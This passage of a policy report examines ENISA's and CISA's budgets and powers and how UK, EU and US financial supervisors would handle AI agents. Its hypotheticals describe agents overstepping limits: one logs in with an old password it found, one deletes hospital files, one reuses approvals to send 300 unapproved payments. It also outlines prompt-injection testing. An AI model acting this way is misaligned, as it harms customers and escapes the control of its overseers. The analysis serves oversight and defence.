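ENISA's revenue over three years seems to show a sharp rise followed by a collapse.

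| Source of revenue | 2024, received | 2025, estimated | 2026, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU subsidy | €25.3 million | €26.0 million | €26.5 million |
| Non-EU countries | €0.9 million | €0.7 million | €0.7 million |
| Other contributions | €16.0 million | €24.5 million | Token entry |
| Total | €42.2 million | €51.2 million | €27.2 million |

The 2025 budget also began with a token entry, which keeps a budget line open without putting a sum in it. ENISA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2025 financial year* (2025) shows that the agency added the €24.5 million during the year through an amending budget, which the EU published on 22 December. The 47 percent fall from the final 2025 budget to the first 2026 budget is therefore weak evidence of a change in the agency's resources.

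The other contributions come from agreements in which the Commission pays ENISA to carry out particular projects. Three large ones overlap:

| Agreement signed | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | €20 million | 2024–2026 | Cybersecurity Support Action |
| December 2024 | €15.25 million | Until the end of 2027 | Reporting platform for digital products, and the Support Action |
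| August 2025 | €36 million | Three years | EU Cybersecurity Reserve, and a small sum for the Commission's cyber situation centre |

Through the Support Action, ENISA tested networks for weaknesses, searched them for intruders, trained staff and helped with incidents. The programme began in 2022 with an extra €15 million, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. ENISA planned to end these services by mid-2026 because the Reserve was replacing them. The 2025 budget does not break down the €24.5 million by project, but these agreements account for most of the externally funded work.

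ENISA often receives money from an agreement in one year and spends it in another. In 2024, it received €16.0 million in other contributions but spent €5.2 million on externally funded projects. Adding the amounts received to the amounts spent would count some of the money twice.

The work programme gives a better idea of what ENISA has available in 2026. ENISA plans €21.9 million of work under the agreements, of which €15.8 million is for direct assistance to states and most of the rest is for the reporting platform. A chart in the same document forecasts €18.0 million in new commitments. Adding one or the other figure to the regular budget gives ENISA between €45 million and €49 million, slightly less than the 2025 total.

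This money is less secure than the subsidy. The Commission decides what it is spent on, and the agreements expire, so ENISA can't count on keeping the contract staff they fund.

### A platform for reporting flaws

ENISA's largest software project is the Single Reporting Platform, which the Cyber Resilience Act required ENISA to have working by 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that finds attackers exploiting a flaw in its product files one report, and the platform passes it to the responsible national response team and to ENISA. Without the platform, the manufacturer might have to contact authorities in each country where it sells the product.

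The December 2024 agreement provides most of the platform's funding. ENISA puts the sum at €11.9 million for 2026 and 2027. The €5.8 million planned for 2026 is more than the agency's core operational budget for that year. The Act itself brought only two extra staff, one of them a seconded national expert.

Whether the platform grows depends on a separate proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted companies to report cyber and data incidents under several laws through a single EU entry point, and ENISA's work programme allows for extending its platform to other laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states instead agreed on 21 October 2026 to seek one entry point in each country, with an information point at EU level. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

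Under the member states' version, ENISA would have less software to build and secure. It could also learn of cross-border incidents later, since reports would reach it through 27 national systems.

### How the Cybersecurity Reserve sends help

The Reserve is a set of contracts with private security companies that the EU can call on in a crisis. Suppose the maker of the invoice agent also sells it to hospitals, and after an update the agent starts logging in to servers and deleting files at dozens of hospitals.

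ENISA will already have chosen the companies and agreed what they will provide, because negotiating a contract during an attack would waste time. The hospitals alert their national authorities. They cannot call on the Reserve themselves, so the country's cyber crisis authority or national response team sends the request to ENISA.

ENISA then assesses the request. The Reserve is for significant or large-scale incidents, which would exclude one copied invoice but probably include damage to dozens of hospitals. If ENISA approves, a contracted team helps the hospitals contain the damage and recover. The national authorities remain in charge of the response.

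The Commission funds the response services by transferring money to ENISA under the 2025 agreement. ENISA pays the contractors, so a country that asks for help does not have to find the money during a crisis. If a country does not use all the response services set aside for it, ENISA can convert the remainder into preparation, such as testing hospitals' defences.

EU institutions and some countries outside the EU can also use the Reserve. Ukraine gained access on 15 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*.

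The Reserve's €36 million over three years comes to €12 million a year, or less than half a million euros for each member state if split evenly. The Reserve can help a few countries with serious incidents, but if an AI agent caused damage across the whole EU at once, ENISA would have to choose which requests to meet.

When an AI agent causes an incident, contractors can disconnect the agent's accounts and restore the files, but only the developer can correct the update.

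### Thirteen more staff requested, no more posts

For 2026, ENISA asked for an extra €11.85 million and 13 more full-time staff. Seven of the 13 were for operational work. The others would have strengthened the agency's own IT security and moved its data centre out of Heraklion, in Crete, where it was closing an office. The EU's adopted budget kept the agency at 83 posts, the same as in 2025, and raised its subsidy by €0.5 million.

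The 83 posts in ENISA's establishment plan don't include contract staff or seconded national experts. With them, the agency had about 130 people in 2024, and the Commission's agreements pay for more. The December 2024 agreement covers three people, mainly to develop the reporting platform. Some of the missing 13 may therefore have been hired on temporary contracts.

ENISA has a reasonable case that it needs more permanent staff. The Cyber Solidarity Act gave it new tasks but no new posts. The agency filled 98 percent of its posts in 2024, up from 87 percent in 2022, so vacancies do not explain the shortage. It also moved 20 posts to new priorities between 2021 and 2024, and it says that cutting its administration further would endanger security, legal and financial work. It may even have to move posts into administration, because the European Court of Auditors found that it broke EU financial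 rules by letting outside staff start financial transactions.

ENISA's own review weakens its case for more resources. The review identified a need for 41 more staff by 2028 but rated 27 of the positions as non-critical. The agency expects to deal with most of these by dropping or rearranging tasks. It has already given lower priority to some legally required tasks.

In December 2024 the member states' governments agreed that ENISA should get "adequate resources" for its extra tasks. They did not commit to a sum, and they told the agency to prioritise.

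### What is left for AI agents?

None of the eight activities in ENISA's work programme is dedicated to AI, so work on AI shares money and staff with work on other technologies. Under the programme, ENISA examines how certification connects to several laws, including the AI Act and laws on data, computer chips and digital identity.

Three of ENISA's activities fit AI agents best. Threat and incident analysts could look for patterns in what agents do. Certification staff could draft a standard way to check an agent's security, if the Commission asked for one. The product security team could help national authorities judge whether an agent sold as software meets the Cyber Resilience Act. Together, these activities have about €2.5 million for operations and a target of 33 subsidy-funded staff to cover every kind of technology. The AI Office has more people than that just for evaluating models.

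These are also the activities where the staff shortage matters most. ENISA marked seven positions across them as "highly critical" for 2026 and warned that it would have to reduce this work without the extra staff. It could still publish advice on AI agents, but it is unlikely to build its own programme for testing them while it is short of staff.

### A second Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Act with a new one, usually called CSA2. A companion directive would simplify parts of NIS2, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Digital Infrastructure* explains that CSA2 would give ENISA a stronger role in coordinating operations and in certification. CSA2 would also create a joint system for finding and reducing security risks in technology supply chains.

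A broader mandate would help ENISA deal with AI agents only if it came with money and staff posts, and the Cyber Resilience Act is a poor precedent for that. The annual EU budget would still set ENISA's subsidy, and the EU has not yet agreed its long-term budget from 2028. The agency's 2026 budget lists no income from fees. Charging companies for certification work would make ENISA less dependent on the subsidy, but would also give it more reason to favour schemes that sell well.

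The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, supports the revised Cybersecurity Act. But it warned about workforce needs, the burden of reporting and restrictions on suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

The restrictions have caused the fiercest argument. The Commission wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which was widely understood to be aimed mainly at China. China's government called it protectionism and threatened to respond. The Netherlands asked the EU to consider possible retaliation, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, which cites Politico. Member states reportedly dropped the power in late November, as Kitson (2026) also found in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China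 as cyber security*.

The EU could still ban equipment from particular companies under the revised text. Joint risk assessments for each sector would consider political as well as technical risks. ENISA already helps with such assessments, and the change may make that work more detailed because judging individual suppliers takes more evidence than naming a country.

Parliament seems to be moving in the same direction. A draft report from its industry committee would target high-risk suppliers instead of countries, at least for solar equipment, according to pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026).

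Member states' governments have negotiated ENISA's own role in the Council with less publicity. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, planned to present a compromise on the agency and certification in June and then leave the talks to Ireland (Tar, 2026, *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June*). By early December, neither the Council nor Parliament appeared to have adopted a formal position on CSA2. After adopting positions, they would still have to agree on a common text, so ENISA will almost certainly start 2027 under the 2019 Act.

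## What can CISA do about AI agents with its budget?

Unlike ENISA, CISA can give orders, but only to the civilian agencies of the US federal government. Companies, states and cities do not have to follow its advice. Its enacted budget fell from about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.6 billion in fiscal 2026, and it has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. For fiscal 2027, the President has requested a further cut, while Senate appropriators have proposed a small rise. CISA has published advice on AI agents, but its latest directive deals with ordinary software flaws. A House bill from November 2026 would require agencies to keep their AI agents under control.

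### Orders for agencies, offers for everyone else

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, a compulsory instruction to federal agencies on securing their information systems. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees CISA, issue these directives to implement the White House budget office's policies and standards. Civilian agencies must comply, but the directives do not cover national security systems or certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies run.

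| Task | Civilian federal agencies | Companies, states and local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws | CISA sets deadlines by directive | CISA recommends the same steps |
| Monitoring networks | Agencies use CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation tools | CISA's CyberSentry sensors cover operators that choose to take part |
| Hunting for intruders | CISA can search without the agency's permission | CISA needs an invitation |
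| Testing defences | CISA scans systems that face the internet | CISA tests those that ask |

Butera, a CISA official, told AFCEA that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch". The main exception is incident reporting, where a 2022 law, CIRCIA, provides for compulsory reports from some companies.

If a federal department used the invoice agent, CISA could search the department's network for signs of what the agent had done and order the department to fix a flaw in it. If a private manufacturer used it, CISA could offer the same help, but the manufacturer could decline. In both cases CISA would need the supplier's consent to look at the server the agent entered.

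### From the President's order to a patched server

In an executive order on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue binding directives on defending civilian systems, according to ExecutiveGov. Eight days later, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which covers patching, the installation of updates that repair security flaws. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed it. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

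Suppose a federal department runs the invoice agent on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, and a researcher finds a flaw in the agent's software. The flaw receives a number in the public list of known vulnerabilities. The department then has to settle four questions:

- Can the public reach the server?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
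- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the server?

For every numbered flaw, CISA publishes whether attackers are exploiting it, whether they can do so by automated means, and how much control they gain. The department must answer whether the public can reach the server, because that depends on how the department has set it up. If the public can reach the server and attackers are already exploiting the flaw by automated means to gain total control, the department would probably face the shortest deadline, which HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize* puts at three days. If the same software ran on an isolated test machine and nobody had exploited the flaw, the department could wait.

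The department installs the patch and in some cases also has to check whether someone broke in beforehand, since a patch does not remove an intruder. The department must let CISA scan its systems and confirm its list of internet addresses and domain names every quarter, so CISA can check part of the work itself. The directive does not bind contractors, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that agencies have to review their contracts with companies that run systems for them.

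Enforcement is the weakest part of this system. CISA can often see when an agency misses a deadline but cannot fine it. Its 2021 directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The directive also covers only part of what can go wrong with an agent. It would cover an attacker taking over the invoice agent through a numbered flaw, but not the login with the old password, which no patch could prevent.

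### What CISA had to spend, and who was left to spend it

CISA's budget fell by about a tenth between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, while its staff fell by about a third.

| Fiscal year | Enacted budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $2.9 billion | Nearly 3,400 before the cuts |
| 2025 | About $2.9 billion | Departures began in early 2025 |
| 2026 | $2.6 billion | About 2,400 in April 2026; roughly 2,200 in November, just after the year ended |

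The 2024 budget is an estimate, inferred from the continuing resolution that funded CISA for the whole of fiscal 2025.

The President requested a cut of about $495 million to CISA's budget for fiscal 2026, according to Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025). Some members of both parties preferred a cut of $134 million. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported in January that Congress had settled on about $300 million below the existing budget. The Department of Homeland Security's funding law passed on 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year and after a 75-day shutdown.

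Congress also tried to stop the loss of staff. It set aside $20 million for hiring, split evenly among five programmes, including threat hunting and vulnerability management. Lawmakers said they expected CISA to expand its workforce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). CISA's acting director later told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles.

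The staff figures are less certain than the budget. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said CISA's staff had fallen from nearly 3,400 to roughly 2,200 (Newsroom America, 2026). He also said the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, could not tell him how many fully onboarded employees CISA has. Senators heard at a hearing the same day that CISA had lost nearly 1,000 people since January 2025, which would leave about 2,400. In September, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA assess what workforce it needs, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026).

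The President's request for fiscal 2027 would eliminate 867 positions at CISA and leave 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The remaining total is several hundred more than the number of people Walkinshaw says work there. The request counts all positions, filled or vacant, and 301 of those it would eliminate were already vacant. CISA could therefore lose many positions without losing more staff, but the cut would make the earlier departures harder to reverse because the agency could no longer refill those posts.

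### Three figures for one cut

News reports on the fiscal 2027 request give three different sums for the cut to CISA, each from a different budget document.

| Reported cut | Document | Comparison | What CISA would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $707 million | White House budget summary | Stopgap funding for 2026, projected over a full year | About $2.2 billion |
| About $361 million | Budget appendix | Probably the same, but for the operating account only | Slightly more than $2 billion for operations |
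| $386 million | CISA's detailed request | The same stopgap funding, for the whole agency | About $2.5 billion |

The administration published its request on 3 April, before Congress had passed the department's 2026 budget. The request therefore used the last continuing resolution as its baseline, as the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) explains. CISA's baseline was probably about $2.9 billion.

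The two smaller figures are probably consistent. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reports that the appendix would leave CISA slightly more than $2 billion. Adding back the $361 million gives about $2.4 billion, close to CISA's earlier operating budget of $2.38 billion. The appendix figure therefore seems to exclude procurement, and cuts in other accounts would explain the remaining $25 million.

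The $707 million is harder to explain, because the White House summary uses the same baseline but gives a much larger cut. The department and CISA did not respond when CyberScoop asked them to clarify. CISA's $386 million is the best figure to use because the agency's request shows which programmes would lose the money. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* still gave almost the same figure, $385 million, in November.

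All three figures overstate the change from CISA's current budget, because Congress had already reduced it to $2.6 billion by the end of April. If the request is about $2.5 billion, it is only about $100 million below the current budget.

### The House cuts and the Senate adds

The two chambers' proposals for fiscal 2027 are about $330 million apart.

| Proposal | Sum for CISA | Compared with enacted 2026 | Latest reported stage |
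|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | $2.35 billion | About 10 percent less | Appropriations Committee approved it on 10 June 2026 |
| Senate proposal | About $2.68 billion | $77 million more | Appropriations Committee published the text on 12 November 2026 |

The House figure is the sum of $1.96 billion for operations and $396 million for procurement in the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a subcommittee text from 3 June. Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the full committee approved a cut of about the same size a week later. If CISA's own figure for the President's request is right, the House bill would give the agency less than he requested.

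Mark Amodei, the Nevada Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, argued that CISA had "strayed from the authority given to it by Congress". In *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*, he said the bill cuts duplicate contracts and positions but still invests in staff and programmes that reduce cyber threats.

The Senate proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions, three times what Congress set aside for 2026. It also calls for CISA to keep at least ten regional offices and a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory, according to MeriTalk.

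The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) said it released its text as part of completing the year's bills. By early December neither chamber appeared to have passed its version, so CISA was presumably running on stopgap funding close to its 2026 level. If Congress does not finish before 3 January, the new Democratic majorities will write the bills. Starks (2026) expects those majorities to scrutinise the cuts to CISA aggressively.

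### Which services would shrink

CISA had already closed some offices for outreach and international work before the President sent Congress his 2027 budget request. Congress has not enacted the larger proposed cuts to testing and monitoring.

| Service | Requested change for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Penetration tests, in which staff attack an operator's systems with its permission | $19.3 million less and up to 240 fewer tests, a fall of about 60 percent |
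| CyberSentry sensors on infrastructure networks | 75 percent less |
| System that combines threat data from across CISA | 55 percent less |
| Threat hunting, vulnerability management and related work | $15.2 million less |
| Regional operations | $42 million less and 71 fewer field advisers |
| Cyber training for partners | $45 million less |
| Joint defence planning and data sharing with companies and other partners | About $29 million less |
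| Procurement for monitoring federal networks | $66 million more |

The White House says in its budget summary that the cuts would return CISA to its "core mission", which it defines as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure. It accuses the agency of focusing on censorship and self-promotion, according to MeriTalk. CISA gives more practical reasons for particular cuts, saying that better technology makes CyberSentry cheaper to run, it can save money on contracts for joint defence work, and partners can find free training elsewhere.

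The cut to penetration tests does not fit the stated mission as well as the extra money for monitoring federal networks does, because operators of critical infrastructure would lose those tests. Cheaper technology may explain the smaller CyberSentry budget, but CISA expects in its own document to save on penetration tests by running fewer of them.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that CISA was spending only $2 million on countering information operations in 2023. He is right that ending that work could not explain a cut of hundreds of millions of dollars. Some Republicans also object, including Don Bacon of Nebraska, who said the administration had "weakened CISA", according to MeriTalk.

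At Michael LoSapio's confirmation hearing on 19 November, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told the President's nominee to lead CISA that the cuts would hit the programmes that warn states and utilities. She pointed to briefings CISA gave in July about a threat to water systems. LoSapio replied that more money does not necessarily mean more security and promised to return with an analysis of the gaps. His general point is reasonable, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* notes that some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. But he did not say which of the proposed cuts he would keep.

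Thompson complained that his committee had received no briefings after outages in November disrupted banks, air travel and federal communications. He told Bazail-Eimil and Miller, in *Bennie Thompson has big plans to clean up DHS in 2027*, that CISA would have reported almost in real time in the past. This is one lawmaker's account and does not prove that the staff cuts caused the lack of briefings.

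### What applies to agents on federal networks now

An AI agent on a federal network is subject to the same security rules as other software. If its code has a known flaw, BOD 26-04 sets the deadline for fixing it. CISA's monitoring tools may detect the agent's software or its accounts. But if the agent works through an employee's account, the network's records may not show whether the employee or the agent took a particular step.

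Advice written specifically for agents is voluntary. In May 2026, US cybersecurity and intelligence agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on securing agents. It recommends introducing agents in stages and keeping people in charge of them, according to ExecutiveGov, which presents it as part of CISA's response to AI threats. A department following this advice might first let the invoice agent read invoices, then draft messages to suppliers, and only later send them, with staff checking its work at each stage before giving it more access. The October incident practices are for companies that develop agents, so they don't cover how a department should run one.

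CISA could probably make some of this advice compulsory without a new law. It can issue directives on the security of civilian federal systems, and these should cover agents running on those systems. But a directive would have to implement an existing policy or standard of the White House budget office, so CISA could not invent its own rules for agents.

CISA would also need staff who understand how agents work. Axios reported in May that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it was not among the agencies with initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Industry sources said CISA had little influence on the government's response to such models.

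### What the AI INSIGHT Act would add

Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the AI INSIGHT Act on 18 November 2026. It would require civilian federal agencies to identify the AI agents on their networks and control what those agents can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. CISA would provide guidance, technical help and operational support. Van Epps describes four controls, which would work as follows if a federal department used the invoice agent:

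- **Inventory:** The department would know that the agent was running, even if one office had installed it without telling the security team.
- **Limited access:** The agent could open invoices and delivery records, but not the mailbox containing the supplier's old password.
- **Monitoring:** A login to an outside server would stand out, because matching invoices does not require one.
- **Shutdown:** Staff could stop the agent and cancel its accounts.

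Limited access would help most, because it could prevent the login. Monitoring and shutdown work only after the agent has done something unexpected, and an agent can copy a file in seconds. But strict limits make an agent less useful. If the missing invoice had been in that mailbox, the agent would have had to ask a person for it.

An inventory that the department compiled once a year would miss an agent that staff started in the morning and deleted by the evening. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a separate bill, calls for organisations to keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory" of their agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). NIST would write the standards, including for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and CISA would help ensure that civilian agencies apply them.

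The AI INSIGHT Act would protect government networks but would not apply to private companies' agents. Reports on the bill mention no extra money for CISA, so the agency might have to take staff from other work to help dozens of departments set up these controls. Like the other pending bills, the bill will lapse on 3 January if Congress does not pass it.

### Specialists and $5 million for testing

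House Republicans introduced three related bills on the same day. The BRIDGE AI Act would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories into CISA. This could ease the shortage of expertise, although a pilot might provide only temporary staff. The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role as the lead agency for the information technology sector, which it would carry out through CISA. That would make the role harder for a later administration to remove, but the role involves coordinating with technology companies, which does not require a power to inspect them. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at CISA to investigate major incidents.

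The Senate's funding proposal would provide at least $5 million for AI-enabled penetration tests, red teaming (simulated attacks) and automated assessments. Civilian agencies could use these to check their own AI systems and prepare for attackers who use AI. In the invoice case, a red team could test whether the agent uses a password it finds, then repeat the test after the department restricts the agent's access.

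The $5 million is less than 0.2 percent of the Senate's proposed budget for CISA. The President's request would save $19.3 million by dropping up to 240 penetration tests, or about $80,000 per test. At that price, $5 million would pay for about 60 tests a year across the whole civilian government. Automated tests may cost less, but departments would have to repeat them whenever a developer updates its model.

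## How do financial regulators supervise AI agents and their suppliers?

Banks, insurers and brokers need permission to operate, so their supervisors can demand documents, inspect the firms, fine them and, in serious cases, stop them doing business. The British and American AI institutes have no such power over developers. Financial supervisors can question a bank about its AI agent, but they often have no authority over the company that trained the agent's model. The EU and the UK now oversee some technology suppliers directly, but neither the UK's list of nine suppliers nor the first EU list, published in November 2025, includes OpenAI or Anthropic.

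### Why a bank cannot refuse

Two UK regulators do most of the supervision. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks at how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, both can order a firm to hand over information.

If the answers are not good enough, section 166 of the Act lets either regulator order a review by a "skilled person", such as an accounting firm or a technology consultancy. The firm under review pays, so a regulator with few AI engineers can bring one in for a particular case without drawing on its own budget. A reviewer who hopes for more work from that firm may be tempted to be lenient, but the regulator can reduce this risk by appointing the reviewer itself.

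In the EU, national authorities carry out most inspections, but the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, mainly draft detailed rules and coordinate national supervisors. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies examine banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees brokers and investment advisers, and FINRA, a private body supervised by the SEC, inspects brokers.

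### Who pays the supervisors

Each year the FCA and the PRA work out how much money they need, consult the industry and divide the sum among groups of firms in similar lines of business. Larger firms pay more. Suppose deposit-takers had to contribute £60 million and one bank held 5 percent of the deposits. That bank would pay £3 million. If the regulator hired AI specialists for £2 million a year and charged the same group for them, the bank would pay another £100,000 a year.

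A regulator funded by a levy still faces limits on its spending, because firms can object to higher fees and ministers who want lighter regulation may support them. Fines add little to its income. The UK regulators can use part of the money from fines to cover enforcement costs, and the rest goes to the Treasury.

The European supervisory authorities depend mainly on contributions from national supervisors and the EU budget, although the markets authority also charges the firms it directly supervises. The ECB charges banks for supervision. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also funds itself through fees, while Congress limits the SEC's spending.

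It is hard to tell from a regulator's total budget how much it spends on AI work. The PRA made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, so its ordinary supervisors will raise the subject with firms. Their salaries are part of the cost of AI supervision, even if they spend most of their time on loans and capital.

### How much freedom firms give their agents

The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about agents in a survey published in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80 percent of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits, and 22 percent had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2 percent gave agents broad autonomy.

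The percentages overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent. They are also shares of firms, so a bank with one small trial may count as much as a bank that uses agents in every department. Even so, agents that can act are now common enough that supervisors need a way to respond when one does something the bank did not want.

### A bank's agent sends payments nobody approved

Suppose a bank offers small businesses an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. The customer is meant to approve each payment before it goes out. One evening the agent finds that it can reuse approvals from earlier in the week, and it sends 300 payments worth £2 million. The money goes to real suppliers, but some customers were disputing the invoices.

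**United Kingdom.** Under UK payment law, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, whether an employee, a software fault or an AI agent sent it.

The regulators would then want to know who was responsible inside the bank. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology, though the bank may have made someone else responsible for this service. To penalise the responsible manager for the bank's breach, the regulator has to show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

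It is not settled what counts as reasonable conduct by a senior manager responsible for an agent. For example, the manager might have approved thorough tests before launch but not after the developer updated the model, or might have relied on the developer's own tests. The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

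An examiner could demand the agent's permissions, its test results, the emails in which staff agreed to connect it to the payment system, and a log of its actions, which may be the decisive evidence. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) calls for "traceability", the ability to identify which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. If the bank being examined recorded only that valid approvals had arrived, it might take days to discover that the agent had reused them.

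The PRA's model-risk principles for banks, known as SS1/23, also apply to many of the larger firms. A bank has to list its models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the developers check them, and monitor them in use. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the principles as "technology-agnostic" but notes that the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

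These principles are easiest to apply to a model that produces a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default, because a checker can later compare the prediction with what happened. The payment agent produces a long series of actions, so a checker would have to run it many times in a mock payment system and look for steps that nobody had thought to forbid.

Separate rules on operational resilience require the bank to set a limit on how long an important service can be unavailable, and to show that it can stay within that limit. These rules would matter once the bank had switched off the agent and had to process payments another way.

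The UK can therefore punish the bank and perhaps a manager without any rule written for agents. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) notes that the UK had no AI-specific regulation for financial firms in January 2026. The FCA considers its existing rulebook flexible enough, and points to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But by the end of June, Breeden had said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

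**European Union.** Supervisors would handle the refund in much the same way. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes the bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, so supervisors would question the board first. DORA covers all information technology, so it applies to agents even though it doesn't name them. The bank must record technology incidents, test its systems and keep a register of its contracts with suppliers, and its supervisor can ask for evidence of all three.

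The AI Act would add little here. Assessing people's creditworthiness is among the high-risk uses it lists, but sending payments is not.

**United States.** The refund depends on whether the customer is a consumer or a small business. Federal rules on electronic payments protect consumers, but their definition of an "unauthorized" transfer excludes transfers that the bank itself initiated. A consumer would probably have to report the payment as an error, which the bank must also investigate and correct. A small business would rely on state commercial law and its contract with the bank.

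Federal examiners have wide access to a bank's records but no British-style statement of responsibilities, so they would have to use internal policies and approvals to work out who had allowed the agent to make payments. Regulators can fine or ban individuals for unsafe practices.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* found that the main US framework for banks' models leaves out autonomous agents. Examiners can still criticise a bank under its general duty to operate safely and soundly. This lets them respond to new technology, but the bank may not learn what they expected until after something has gone wrong.

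### Guidance that mentions agents by name

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that an AI agent may act without human approval, go beyond what its user intended, or take so many steps that its reasoning is hard to reconstruct. It suggested that firms track what agents do, restrict what they can access and decide where a person has to step in. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses. Inspectors are also likely to ask about these risks now that FINRA has published them.

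The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, went further in November 2025 by proposing AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents and would apply to all the financial institutions it regulates. An institution would list its uses of AI and assess each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The payment agent would score higher on reliance if it could send payments rather than only draft them, even if the underlying model stayed the same. The AI Act's risk classes do not reflect that change as easily.

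The Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. According to Business Quarter, they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The Board cannot fine anyone, so their effect will depend on whether national regulators build them into their own supervision.

### Attacking a bank to test it

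Besides reviewing documents, regulators use simulated attacks to check firms' defences. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, a specialist company studies who might attack a particular bank and how they would do it. A second company then attacks the bank's live systems in the same way, without most of the staff knowing about the exercise. The regulators see the results and track the repairs. DORA requires similar tests, normally at least every three years, at firms that supervisors select.

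This is called threat-led testing, and it could show how an agent responds to an attack. The testers might hide an instruction in an invoice to see whether the payment agent obeys it. The ECB lists such manipulation, known as prompt injection, among the dangers of agents, along with excessive access to internal tools and weak human oversight, according to Portfolio.hu's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026).

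A simulated attack might not uncover the fault in the payment case, because the agent reused the approvals without any attacker telling it to. To find the fault, the bank would need an alignment evaluation, in which testers leave old approvals within the agent's reach and count how often it uses them. Few banks have much experience with such tests.

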